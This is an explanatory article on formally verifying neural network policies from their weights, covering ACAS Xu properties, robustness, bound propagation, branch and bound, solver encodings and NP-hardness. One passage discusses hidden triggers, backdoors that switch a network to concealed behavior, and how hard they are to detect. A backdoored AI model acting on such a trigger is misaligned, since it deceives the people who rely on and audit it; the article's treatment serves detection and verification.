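# Which behavioral properties of a neural network policy can be checked from its weights

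## What it means to check a behavior from the weights

Neural network verification is the study of how to use a trained network's weights, rather than a record of its past behavior, to prove what it will do. Much of the early work concerned aircraft controllers, where one wrong output can kill people. The same methods apply whenever someone wants to know in advance how another party's software will act.

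Suppose two software agents are about to negotiate a sale, and the seller's owner gives the buyer the seller's exact weights. The buyer can then run a perfect copy of the seller to find out, for example, whether it would accept 83 with two rounds left. But the buyer probably cares about a broader property, such as whether the seller accepts every offer of 80 or more, or whether any odd combination of inputs makes it back out. Each run of the copy tests only one input, and there are far too many inputs to test them all. The buyer can therefore have a complete description of the function without knowing what it does on every input.

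### A network small enough to check by hand

An agent's *policy* is the function that maps its observations, and any memory it keeps, to an action. A neural network often computes this function. The simplest kind, a *feedforward network*, passes numbers through a stack of layers in one direction. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, writes a layer as $f(Ax + b)$. The layer multiplies its inputs $x$ by a table of numbers $A$, adds a constant from the list $b$ to each result, and applies a fixed activation function $f$. The *weights* are the numbers in every layer's $A$ and $b$. Together with the architecture (the number of layers, their widths, and the activation function), the weights determine the function the network computes.

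The most convenient activation for proofs is the *ReLU*, $\max(0, z)$, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A unit is active when its sum $z$ is positive and inactive otherwise. Once we know which units are active, the whole network reduces to a single linear formula. The difficulty is that a network with $n$ units can have up to $2^n$ combinations of active and inactive units.

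Bollig gives two tiny networks with the same architecture, two inputs, three ReLU units and one output. The first has only 0, 1 and −1 as weights, and a little algebra shows that it returns the larger of its two inputs. The second has less friendly weights:

$$N(x_1,x_2) = 0.24\,\mathrm{ReLU}(0.33x_1+0.2x_2) + 0.84\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-0.1x_1+1.13x_2) + 0.97\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1.03x_1-1.03x_2) + 0.07$$

Bollig lists three of the network's outputs: 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). From these, the network seems to compute a slightly noisy maximum. Suppose somebody claims that for all inputs between 0 and 10, the output is within 0.1 of the larger input. Checking the weights shows that this is false, but it takes some casework. While the second of the three units is active, the output is at most 0.07 above the larger input and at most 0.006 below it, so the claim holds.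 But that unit becomes inactive once the first input is more than 11.3 times the second, and the error grows from there. At (10, 0) the output is 10.853. The inputs that violate the claim fill just under 4 percent of the square, so twenty random tests would miss all of them nearly half the time.

The assertion becomes true if both inputs are restricted to between 1 and 10, and the proof is short. The second unit's sum cannot fall below −0.1 × 10 + 1.13 × 1 = 0.13, so the unit stays active. The network is then a linear formula in each of two cases, depending on which input is larger. In each case the error is largest at a corner. The largest error overall is about 0.062, at (1, 1).

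### Properties

The assertion about the maximum is an example of a *property*, a precise statement about a policy's behavior that is either true or false of it. Most of the properties that people have managed to prove share one shape:

$$\text{for every input } x \text{ in } X, \text{ the output } f(x) \text{ lies in } Y.$$

Here $X$ is the *input region*, usually a box given by a range for each input, and $Y$ is the set of acceptable outputs. The same weights can satisfy a property over one region and violate it over a slightly larger one, as in the small network example.

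The standard example comes from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied a prototype made of 45 networks with 300 ReLU units each. Every network takes five numbers (the distance to an intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and returns a score for each of five possible advisories, which are clear of conflict and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. One of the properties they checked covers a near head-on approach. $X$ contains every situation in which the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians of dead ahead, on a relative heading of at least 3.10 radians, with the drone flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. $Y$ contains every output in which "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. Katz and colleagues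 proved that every input in $X$ produces an output in $Y$ for all 42 networks on which they tried it.

The seller's promise has the same form. Suppose its network takes the offered price, the number of rounds left and the stock on hand, and scores the actions "accept", "counter" and "walk away". Then $X$ might be all inputs with a price from 80 to 200, 1 to 10 rounds left and 1 to 50 units in stock, and $Y$ all outputs in which "accept" scores highest.

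Writing the property down is a separate task, and people get it wrong. Katz and colleagues also checked whether "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. This was false for 35 of 36 networks. The counterexamples were real, but the property was too strict. The networks lean toward repeating their previous advice even when the intruder is far away, and on reflection this behavior was acceptable. For other tasks, it may be impossible to write the property down. Bollig points out that nobody can state formally which pictures show a dog, and that someone who could would hardly need a network to recognize one.

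### Proof and testing

Testing means running the policy on chosen inputs and looking at the results. Earlier certification work on the collision avoidance system used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues consider that insufficient for the networks, which take a continuous range of inputs, because a fault can lie between any two tested points.

A *verifier* is a program that takes weights and a property and tries either to prove the property or to find a *counterexample*, an admissible input on which the property fails. Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, found a counterexample to the rule that, with a large vertical separation and a previous "weak left", the network should either repeat "weak left" or report no conflict. Simulations had already found the same discrepancy. Tests are often good at finding faults, but they can't show that none remain over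 a continuous region.

A verifier is *sound* if it never declares a false property proved, and *complete* if, given enough time, it always proves or disproves the property. Soundness alone doesn't make a verifier useful, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) lists Marabou, a descendant of Reluplex, as sound and complete, and other tools such as nnenum and PyRAT as sound only. When a tool that is only sound returns "unknown", the result doesn't show whether the policy has the property.

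In practice, "complete" and "sound" mean a bit less than they seem to. Reluplex is complete, but it ran out of time when checking whether one of the networks never advises a strong turn when vertical separation is large, a property covering almost the whole range of inputs. Katz and colleagues proved their method sound for exact arithmetic, but their program used floating-point numbers, which introduce rounding errors. They took steps to limit these errors but acknowledged that the steps do not guarantee soundness.

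### Why a complete verifier can run out of time

Complexity theory sorts problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with the size of the input. The class *P* contains the problems that some algorithm solves in time polynomial in that size. *NP* contains the problems for which every yes-answer has a certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, though finding the certificate may be hard.

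Boolean satisfiability is the usual example. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of values makes a formula true, where the formula is built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not". For "(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C)", one certificate is A true, B false, C true, which anyone can check in a few seconds. Finding a certificate can be much harder. A formula with 300 variables has $2^{300}$ assignments, about $10^{90}$, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. One ACAS Xu network has at most that many combinations of active and inactive units.

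A problem is in the class *co-NP* if its no-answers have certificates that can be checked quickly. Deciding whether a formula is false under every assignment is in co-NP, since a single satisfying assignment shows that the answer is no. Deciding whether a ReLU network behaves acceptably on every input in a region is also in co-NP, since a counterexample can be checked by running the network once. A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and *NP-complete* if it is also in NP; *co-NP-complete* is defined the same way for co-NP. Bollig shows that deciding whether some input to a ReLU network meets given linear conditions is NP-complete, and that the corresponding question about every input is co-NP-complete. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that, even for networks four units wide that take a single number between 0 and 1, deciding whether some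 input gives zero is NP-complete and deciding whether the output always stays within a bound is co-NP-complete.

If the seller's policy is bad, a short proof of this exists, and whoever finds it can convince anyone. But no known method always produces a short proof when the policy is good.

All this rests on the conjecture that P and NP differ. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, it is often regarded as the most fundamental conjecture in theoretical computer science. It was still open in December 2026, when the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow restated his belief in it in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). In October 2026 OpenAI's model refuted a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed for satisfiability grows like 2 raised to a constant multiple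 of the number of variables $n$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave a refutation with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. This doesn't help verifiers in practice, because OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, as Szeider worked out in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the solvers already in use.

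NP-hardness concerns the worst case, though. Fortnow notes that even if P ≠ NP, solvers could still work well on the problems people care about. Katz and colleagues saw something similar: after their program had split cases on about a tenth of the ReLU units, it often didn't need to split on the rest.

### From one decision to open-ended conduct

Everything so far concerns one decision over a region of inputs. The buyer may also want to compare decisions, for example to check whether a higher offer ever turns an acceptance into a refusal, or whether the buyer's nationality makes a difference. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, shows that questions of this kind are co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, so in theory they are no harder than questions about a single decision. In practice they are harder to check. Katz and colleagues handled one such comparison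 by putting two copies of the network side by side, which doubles the number of ReLU units, and succeeded only on small networks.

A comparison is harder when someone may have hidden a *trigger* in a network, meaning an input pattern that switches the network to a behavior it does not otherwise show. Looking for a trigger means asking whether a single pattern works on every input in a set. Wurm proves that this question is one level above ordinary verification in the hierarchy of complexity classes, at least for triggers built from a fixed set of values.

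The next properties concern trajectories. A negotiation runs over many rounds, and each action affects what the agent observes next, so the verifier needs a model of the environment as well as the weights. Engineers call a policy and its environment run together a *closed loop*. Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy whose choices withstand small input errors at every step can still reach an unsafe state, because the errors compound. If the run has no time limit, the difficulty changes in kind. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that a ReLU network four units wide, applied repeatedly to its own output, is Turing complete, meaning it can carry out any computation a computer can.

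The environment may also contain an opponent. The claim "No buyer, whatever its strategy, gets an average price below 80" covers every possible strategy, including ones nobody has thought of. If the rules of the game are fixed, the claim is still precise, and checking it is hard mostly because of the computation required. Marzari and colleagues study cooperating agents and leave strategic opponents as an open problem.

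Last, suppose the seller is a language model that reads email, drafts contracts and looks things up, and the buyer wants to know that it "deals honestly". No one has written down the region $X$ of situations that such an agent may meet, or the set $Y$ of honest replies. A verifier therefore has no property to check yet, and faster computers would not help much.

### What the weights leave out

Even the ACAS Xu prototype's behavior depends on more than its networks' weights. Each of its 45 networks handles one combination of the previous advice and the time until vertical separation is lost, so code outside the networks has to store the previous advice and select the right network. If that code selects the wrong one, the aircraft may turn the wrong way even though every proof about the networks remains valid.

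A language-model agent has many more such parts. Its prompt, the standing instructions that its operator places before each conversation, can make the same weights act as a seller with a floor price of 60 or of 90. Its tools, such as a search engine or a payment system, determine what it can read and what effects its output can have. The weights give a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the sampling settings determine how the program chooses among them. A reply with a probability of 1 percent may never appear if the program always takes the most likely option, but will appear about once in a hundred draws if it samples in proportion to the probabilities.

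Some networks are harder to check because they carry an internal state from one step to the next. Marzari and colleagues argue that a verifier should consider only the states that a real history of interactions could produce. Existing methods usually cannot identify those states, so they include impossible ones and report failures that could never happen. The same problem arises with an agent that keeps notes in a file, because a verifier would have to determine what the file might contain.

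The code around the model can also make a promise easier to check. Suppose a few lines of ordinary software accept every offer of 80 or more before the network sees it. The seller's promise then holds whatever the weights are, and the buyer can confirm it by reading those lines and checking that every offer passes through them.

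## Guarantees over a region of inputs and how they are proved

Proving the claim about Bollig's small network took some casework by hand. Programs can do the same kind of casework on much larger networks if they are given an explicit set of inputs and a condition on the output that they can calculate with.

### Local robustness

Write $D(x)$ for the decision that a policy makes on input $x$. The policy is *locally robust* at an input $x_0$, with radius $\delta$, if

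$$D(x) = D(x_0) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ with } \|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \delta.$$

The double bars stand for the largest change in any single input, so the region is a box that extends $\delta$ to each side of $x_0$. Suppose the seller accepts an offer of 83. It is robust there with radius 1 if it accepts every offer from 82 to 84, even when the number of rounds left and the stock also change by up to 1.

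Interest in this property grew out of work on image classifiers, which can give a different answer after a change to the pixels that no person would notice. Researchers look for such changes with attacks, programs that adjust the input step by step toward a wrong answer. An attack can fail even when a misclassified input exists, as Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) show in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. They took a picture of a handwritten 8 and allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attack with 200 steps and ten random restarts found nothing that changed the classification, but an exhaustive search found a version that the network classified as a 2.

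Katz and colleagues tested one ACAS Xu network for robustness at five arbitrary points with five radii. For one point, they proved robustness with radius 0.025 and found a counterexample with radius 0.05. For another, they proved robustness with radius 0.1, but the proof took about four hours, compared with six seconds for radius 0.01.

The definition takes the policy's own decision at $x_0$ as the standard, so a seller that refuses an offer of 150 and every offer near it is robust there, even if it should accept. Researchers often require more of classifiers. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) requires the classifier to output the true label throughout the region, so somebody has to supply the true label for each $x_0$. Robustness at every input isn't desirable, because a seller that accepts only offers of 80 or more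 has to change its decision at 80 and cannot be robust there.

### Rules over a hand-written region

A safety rule doesn't start from what the policy does at some chosen point. People write down both the region and the acceptable decisions, using what they know about the task. One of the ten rules that Katz and colleagues wrote for ACAS Xu is that if an intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network should advise "strong right". Let $\rho$ be the distance to the intruder in feet, $\theta$ the angle at which it appears, $\psi$ its heading relative to the drone's, and $v_{\text{own}}$ and $v_{\text{int}}$ the two speeds in feet per second. The region is then

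$$250 \le \rho \le 400, \quad 0.2 \le \theta \le 0.4, \quad -\pi \le \psi \le -\pi + 0.005,$$
$$100 \le v_{\text{own}} \le 400, \quad 0 \le v_{\text{int}} \le 400.$$

Angles are in radians and run counterclockwise, so a positive $\theta$ puts the intruder on the left. Since the lowest score wins, the demand on the output is

$$s_{\text{strong right}} < s_a \quad \text{for each of the other four advisories } a.$$

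Katz and colleagues proved this for the network that handles a previous advice of "clear of conflict" and no time left until vertical separation is lost. The proof took a little over five hours. Some of their other rules cover much larger regions or make a different kind of demand:

| Situation | Demand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder more than 55,947 feet away and far slower than the drone | "Clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | Proved for 41 networks, out of time on 4 |
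| Intruder directly ahead, flying away more slowly than the drone | "Clear of conflict" does not score lowest | Proved for all 42 networks tried |
| Intruder at least 12,000 feet away, to the side or behind | "Clear of conflict" scores lowest | Proved for the one network tried |
| Intruder 2,000 to 7,000 feet away, slightly to the right, after "weak right" | "Strong left" scores lowest | Proved for the one network tried |

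A safety property can closely resemble local robustness. Marzari and colleagues describe a robot with an obstacle directly ahead and a noisy distance sensor. The region is a small box around one sensor reading, as in local robustness, but the safety property requires only that "left" or "right" score higher than "forward". If noise makes the robot turn right instead of left, the policy isn't robust at that reading, but it is still safe.

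### Why this form suits proof

In all of these properties, the region is explicit and the demand is linear, meaning that it compares weighted sums of the network's outputs. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) uses this to reduce every such property to whether one number is positive throughout the region. For the "strong right" rule, the verifier subtracts the score of "strong right" from each of the other four scores and takes the smallest difference. These operations are simple enough to add to the network as extra layers. The rule holds if the new output is positive everywhere in the region. Any input there that makes the output zero or negative is a counterexample. An "or" in the demand, as in the robot example, is handled the same way, but with the largest difference instead of the smallest.

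Once we know which units are active, the network is a linear formula, and the conditions that keep those units active are linear inequalities. Finding the formula's largest value under these inequalities is a *linear program*, which standard solvers handle quickly even with thousands of variables.

A network with two units is enough to show how verifiers avoid solving a separate program for every combination of active and inactive units. Suppose an agent trades repeatedly with one counterpart and can cooperate or defect in each round. Let $x_1$ be the share of past rounds in which the counterpart defected, and $x_2$ the share of the game already played. Both lie between 0 and 1. The agent's network computes a defection score

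$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1),$$

and the agent defects if the score reaches 1.25. The counterpart has the weights and wants to prove that the agent never defects, which means that $y < 1.25$ on the whole square of possible inputs.

The claim is true. The largest score is 1, which the network reaches whenever $x_1 = 1$, because the two units then contribute $1 - x_2$ and $x_2$. Nobody can find the maximum by inspection in a network of realistic size, so a verifier has to compute an upper bound on it and then tighten that bound.

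### Interval bounds

The method that requires the least computation finds a lowest and a highest possible value for every quantity in the network, one layer at a time. Gowal and colleagues describe each input range by its midpoint $\mu$ and its half-width $r$. After a layer with weights $W$ and constants $b$, the new midpoints are $W\mu + b$ and the new half-widths are $|W|r$, where $|W|$ is $W$ without its minus signs.

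In the example, both inputs have midpoint 0.5 and half-width 0.5. The sums that enter the two units are $z_1 = x_1 - x_2$ and $z_2 = x_1 + x_2 - 1$. The midpoint of $z_1$ is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and its half-width is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The midpoint of $z_2$ is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0 and its half-width is also 1. Both sums therefore lie between −1 and 1. The ReLU never falls as its input rises, so we can apply it to the endpoints, and each unit's output lies between 0 and 1. The score is the sum of the two outputs, so it lies between 0 and 2.

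This calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice. The bound of 2 is correct but too loose to prove the claim. For the score to reach 2, both sums would have to equal 1. The first equals 1 only at (1, 0) and the second only at (1, 1), so $x_2$ would have to be 0 and 1 at once. The calculation loses the fact that both sums contain the same $x_2$, because an interval stores only its two endpoints.

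Intervals can be enough on a small region. Within a radius of 0.1 around the point (0.8, 0.5), both sums lie between 0.1 and 0.5, so the score is at most 1 and the agent cooperates throughout the box. This proves local robustness at that point. It also shows that both units stay active, so the network equals the linear formula $2x_1 - 1$ on this box. Tjeng and colleagues call a unit *stable* if it is always active or always inactive over the region, and *unstable* otherwise. They say their verifier could handle networks with over 100,000 ReLUs partly because a large share of the units were stable. Stable units help most in proofs of local robustness, because a smaller box leaves fewer units unstable.

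### Linear relaxation

To keep track of the shared $x_2$, a verifier can carry formulas through the network instead of numbers. The ReLU's bend gets in the way, so the verifier replaces the ReLU with straight lines that are guaranteed to lie above or below it. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, gives the standard version. If $z$ lies between $l$ and $u$, with $l$ negative and $u$ positive, then

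$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \ge 0, \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \ge z, \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

The upper line connects the ReLU's values at the two ends of the range. The three lines enclose a triangle, and the ReLU's graph runs along two of its sides.

In the example $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, so the upper line is $(z + 1)/2$. Substituting it for both units gives

$$y \le \frac{(x_1 - x_2) + 1}{2} + \frac{(x_1 + x_2 - 1) + 1}{2} = x_1 + \frac{1}{2}.$$

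Now $x_2$ cancels. Since $x_1$ is at most 1, the score is at most 1.5, which is better than 2 but still above 1.25.

The remaining error comes from the gap between the lines and the ReLU, which *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) calls the relaxation error. At (1, 0), for example, $z_2$ is 0, so the second unit contributes nothing to the true score, but its upper line has the value 0.5.

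Deeper networks need the same substitution many times. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, work backward from the output. To find an upper bound, their method replaces a unit with its upper line if the unit raises the output and with a lower line if it reduces the output. It then rewrites the result in terms of the layer before, and repeats this until only the inputs remain. The maximum of this expression over a box is found by setting each input with a positive coefficient to the top of its range and each input with a negative coefficient to the bottom. Since the method only needs a line above and a line below the activation function, it also works for smooth activations such as the sigmoid.

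The lower line can be $\alpha z$ for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, since such a line never rises above the ReLU. Suppose the counterpart wants a lower bound on the score when $x_1$ is at least 0.75. Setting $\alpha = 0$ for both units gives a bound of 0, while $\alpha = 1$ gives $z_1 + z_2 = 2x_1 - 1$, which is at least 0.5, the true minimum. Over the whole square, though, $\alpha = 1$ gives only −1, so $\alpha = 0$ is better. Zhang and colleagues chose the slope separately for each unit and certified radii up to 26 percent larger than those from an earlier method that kept the upper and lower lines parallel. Later verifiers tune the slopes by gradient ascent. Poor tuning can loosen the bound but cannot make it false, because every slope in the range gives a valid bound.

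A verifier that stopped here would return "unknown" for the claim $y < 1.25$.

### Branch and bound

The verifier splits the problem into two cases, one where an unstable unit is active and one where it is inactive. Within each case that unit is exactly linear, so its relaxation error disappears. The verifier then computes new bounds for each case, closes the cases whose bounds prove the property, and splits the others again.

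In the example, if the first unit is inactive, then $x_1 \le x_2$ and the unit contributes 0. The score is then the second unit's output, which interval bounds already limit to 1, so the property is proved in this case.

If the first unit is active, then $x_1 \ge x_2$ and it contributes exactly $x_1 - x_2$. With the upper line for the second unit, the bound becomes

$$y \le (x_1 - x_2) + \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} = 1.5x_1 - 0.5x_2,$$

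which is 1.5 at (1, 0). That is no better than before, so the verifier has to split the second unit as well. If the second unit is inactive, the score is $x_1 - x_2$. If it is active, the score is $2x_1 - 1$. Neither can exceed 1, and the proof is complete:

| Case | Score | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 \le x_2$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ | 1 |
| $x_1 \ge x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2 \le 1$ | $x_1 - x_2$ | 1 |
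| $x_1 \ge x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1$ | $2x_1 - 1$ | 1 |

The three rows cover the whole square, so together they form a certificate that the agent never defects on these inputs, and anyone can check each row in a few seconds. Two units have four combinations of active and inactive, but the proof needed only three cases because one was settled without splitting on the second unit. On large networks, a proof can skip far more combinations. For the "strong right" rule, Katz and colleagues' program made 58,914 splits and never nested more than 46 of them, on a network with 300 units. In the worst case, the number of cases still grows exponentially with the number of units.

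The same search can disprove a false claim. Suppose the counterpart had claimed that $y < 0.9$. The relaxed bound $x_1 + 1/2$ is largest where $x_1 = 1$, so it makes sense to run the real network at such a point. At (1, 0.5) the score is 1, which disproves the claim. In the general scheme of Bunel and colleagues, the verifier looks for inputs that violate the claim while it lowers the bounds, and it stops as soon as it finds one.

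A verifier can also split the inputs instead of the units. Halving the range of $x_1$ gives bounds of 2/3 on the lower half and 4/3 on the upper half. Halving the upper half again gives 0.9 and 1.2, so this also proves the claim with three cases. But splitting inputs is less efficient for proving tighter bounds. Proving $y < 1.01$ this way would require halving the top piece seven times. No finite number of cuts proves $y \le 1$, because some box always contains the corner (1, 0), where the second unit's upper line is above the unit's true value. The table above proves all of these claims at once.

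Bunel and colleagues found that splitting input ranges works very well on small problems with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu, which has five. A network that takes images has thousands of inputs, and halving the range of one barely changes the bounds.

With thousands of unstable units, the order of the splits matters a lot. Bunel and colleagues' strategy quickly estimates how much each possible split would improve the bound and picks the best. *Learning to Split* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to guide the choice. After each split, a verifier can recompute the ranges of the other units, which may show that some are stable in the new case. This doesn't happen in the example, because $x_1 \ge x_2$ doesn't determine the sign of $x_1 + x_2 - 1$.

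The fast bounds can be loose after a split, because back-substitution ends by taking a maximum over the whole box, and that maximum may lie outside the case under study. Suppose a deeper network leaves the formula $2x_1 - x_2$ to bound in the case $x_1 \le x_2$. Its maximum over the whole square is 2, at (1, 0), which is outside the case. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) solves this by adding a multiple of the condition to the formula. Within the case, $x_2 - x_1$ is never negative, so adding $\beta(x_2 - x_1)$ with any $\beta \ge 0$ can't lower the formula, and the maximum of the new formula over the square is still a valid upper bound. With $\beta = 1$ the new formula is $x_1$, and the bound drops from 2 to 1, which is exact. Linear-programming solvers can use such conditions directly, but they are slow and hard to run on graphics processors. The paper reports that its method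 cut verification times by up to three orders of magnitude.

### Exact encodings for general solvers

Instead of writing a special search, one can describe the network exactly and hand it to a general-purpose solver. A *mixed-integer program* is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng and colleagues give each unstable unit a variable $a$ that is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is inactive. For a unit in the example with input $z$ and output $d$, the conditions are

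$$d \ge 0, \quad d \ge z, \quad d \le a, \quad d \le z + 1 - a, \quad a \in \{0, 1\}.$$

If $a = 1$, the second and fourth conditions force $d = z$. If $a = 0$, the first and third force $d = 0$. So the conditions describe the ReLU exactly. If we let $a$ take any value between 0 and 1, the largest possible $d$ is $(z + 1)/2$, which is the upper line from before. The relaxation is therefore the exact encoding without the requirement that $a$ be 0 or 1, and the solver restores that requirement through its own branch and bound. Stable units don't need the variable $a$, so Tjeng and colleagues first compute interval bounds, which are fast to compute, and solve slower linear programs only for units that those bounds don't show to be stable.

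*Satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) solvers decide whether a formula that mixes logic and arithmetic has a solution. Each unit becomes a statement of the form "if $z \ge 0$ then $d = z$, otherwise $d = 0$". The user adds the region and the opposite of the property, here $y \ge 1.25$. A solution is a counterexample, and if the solver shows that none exists, the property holds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that every specification in the field's annual competition also describes what a counterexample would look like.

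General SMT solvers do badly on these formulas because they tend to try the combinations of active and inactive units one by one. Katz and colleagues tested four of them on eight simple queries about ACAS Xu networks, with a four-hour limit. Two solved none, and the other two solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial mixed-integer solver, solved three, and Reluplex solved all eight. Reluplex starts from trial values that may violate some of the conditions. It repairs the linear conditions first, then the ReLUs whose input and output don't match. It splits a unit into active and inactive cases only after repairing it five times.

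These encodings are exact for real numbers, but computers round numbers when they run networks. The competition's earlier rules allowed a small tolerance in checking counterexamples, so a proof and a counterexample for the same property could both count as correct, as Ladner and colleagues point out. The 2026 rules require a counterexample to satisfy the original specification without tolerance, though cases very close to the boundary can still depend on the software that runs the network. The margin in the example is 0.25, far larger than any rounding error, but rounding is a greater concern when a property holds with no margin.

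### What the certificate leaves open

The certificate for the two-unit agent covers inputs between 0 and 1. Correctly computed shares always lie in that range, but a bug in the program that computes them could produce a value outside it. Suppose the program counts the current round among the defections but not among the rounds played. After six defections it could report $x_1 = 6/5 = 1.2$. With $x_2 = 0.5$ the score is 1.4, and the agent defects. The certificate is still correct because it doesn't cover this input. The counterpart would need either a separate argument that the surrounding code keeps every input within range or a new proof over a larger region.

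Even when every input is in range, the region a proof covers may be far smaller than its verbal description suggests. The ACAS Xu rule is described as covering an intruder that is "near and approaching from the left", but its inequalities let the relative heading vary by only 0.005 radians, or about 0.3 degrees. An intruder that approaches from the left on a heading one degree outside that range isn't covered. The region takes up roughly one part in 176 million of the full range of inputs.

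A box can also include situations that never occur. The example's square contains the point (1, 0), where no rounds have been played but the counterpart has defected in every past round. Such points can produce irrelevant counterexamples, but they don't invalidate a proof, because a claim that holds for the whole box also holds for the situations in it that can occur.

Since nobody has a complete specification for such networks, Ehlers proposes stating conditions under which a certain output is clearly right and verifying that the network gives that output. The value of the result depends on how well people choose the conditions. A proof about each decision also doesn't show what happens over a whole game.

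Finally, a correct proof can certify a bad decision. The two-unit agent never defects, even if the counterpart has defected in every round. The counterpart may welcome this guarantee, since it can now exploit the agent without fear of retaliation. The agent's owner would probably have preferred a network for which the proof fails. Verification cannot settle which of them is right, because the weights determine the score but don't determine which scores are good.

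## Why exact checking is NP-hard

The proof for the two-unit agent took three cases. On larger networks, the number of cases can grow exponentially. Probably no method can always avoid this, because a program that could quickly settle every such question about ReLU networks could also quickly solve every problem in NP.

The proof uses a *reduction*, a fast procedure that translates each instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. It starts from *3-SAT*, a restricted form of Boolean satisfiability. A *literal* is a variable or its negation, a *clause* joins up to three literals with "or", and the formula joins its clauses with "and". 3-SAT is NP-complete despite these restrictions. If the procedure can turn every such formula into a network and a property, then a fast complete verifier could be used to solve 3-SAT quickly.

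### A network that counts satisfied clauses

Wurm gives the network one input per variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. A verifier also has to consider inputs such as 0.3, which stand for neither, so the construction has to ensure that fractions never produce a false solution.

For a variable $a$ with input $z$, four ReLU units compute a score for each of the two literals:

$$\alpha_a = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z - \tfrac12) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z - 1), \qquad \alpha_{\neg a} = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12 - z) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-z).$$

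The score of $a$ is 0 until $z$ reaches 1/2, then rises linearly to 1 at $z = 1$ and stays there. The score of "not $a$" is its mirror image around $z = 1/2$, so at most one of them is positive, and both are 0 at $z = 1/2$.

For each clause, the network adds the scores of the clause's literals and clamps the sum $s$ to the range from 0 to 1 by computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(s) - \mathrm{ReLU}(s - 1)$. Without the clamp, a clause with three true literals would count as 3 and could make up for two clauses that have none. The output $M$ is the sum of the clamped values over all clauses.

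Take the formula "(a or b) and (not a or b)". Its network gives these values:

| Inputs for a and b | Score of a | Score of not a | Score of b | First clause | Second clause | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/2, 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4, 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

When every input is 0 or 1, the output is the number of satisfied clauses. Any other input can be rounded to such an assignment by changing values above 1/2 to 1 and the rest to 0. If the rounded assignment makes a clause false, then every literal in that clause is false. For a false literal $a$, the original input was at most 1/2, and for a false literal "not $a$", it was above 1/2. The literal's score is 0 in both cases, so the clause adds nothing to the original output. Each clause that the rounded assignment satisfies adds at most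 1, so no input gives a higher output than the assignment it rounds to. In the last row, (0.4, 0.7) gives 1, while the assignment it rounds to, (0, 1), gives 2.

For a formula with $m$ clauses, the output therefore reaches $m$ exactly when the formula has a solution. If the formula has none, the output never exceeds $m - 1$, so the answer doesn't depend on a tiny rounding error. The property to verify is that the output stays below $m$ for all inputs between 0 and 1, which holds exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. With $n$ variables, the network has only $4n + 2m + 1$ units, or 3,201 for a formula with 300 variables and 1,000 clauses.

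A complete verifier would therefore determine whether the formula has a solution, so no complete verifier runs in polynomial time on every network unless P = NP.

### The gap in the first proof

Katz and colleagues gave a proof of this kind in their 2017 paper on Reluplex, with simpler parts. "Not $x$" was $1 - x$, and "$x$ or $y$ or $w$" was $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x - y - w)$. These work when every input is 0 or 1, but fractions can fool them. The formula

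$$(a \lor b) \land (a \lor \neg b) \land (\neg a \lor b) \land (\neg a \lor \neg b)$$

has no solution, because every assignment makes one of the four clauses false. But if both inputs are 1/2, the literals in each clause add up to 1, every clause counts as satisfied, and the output is 4.

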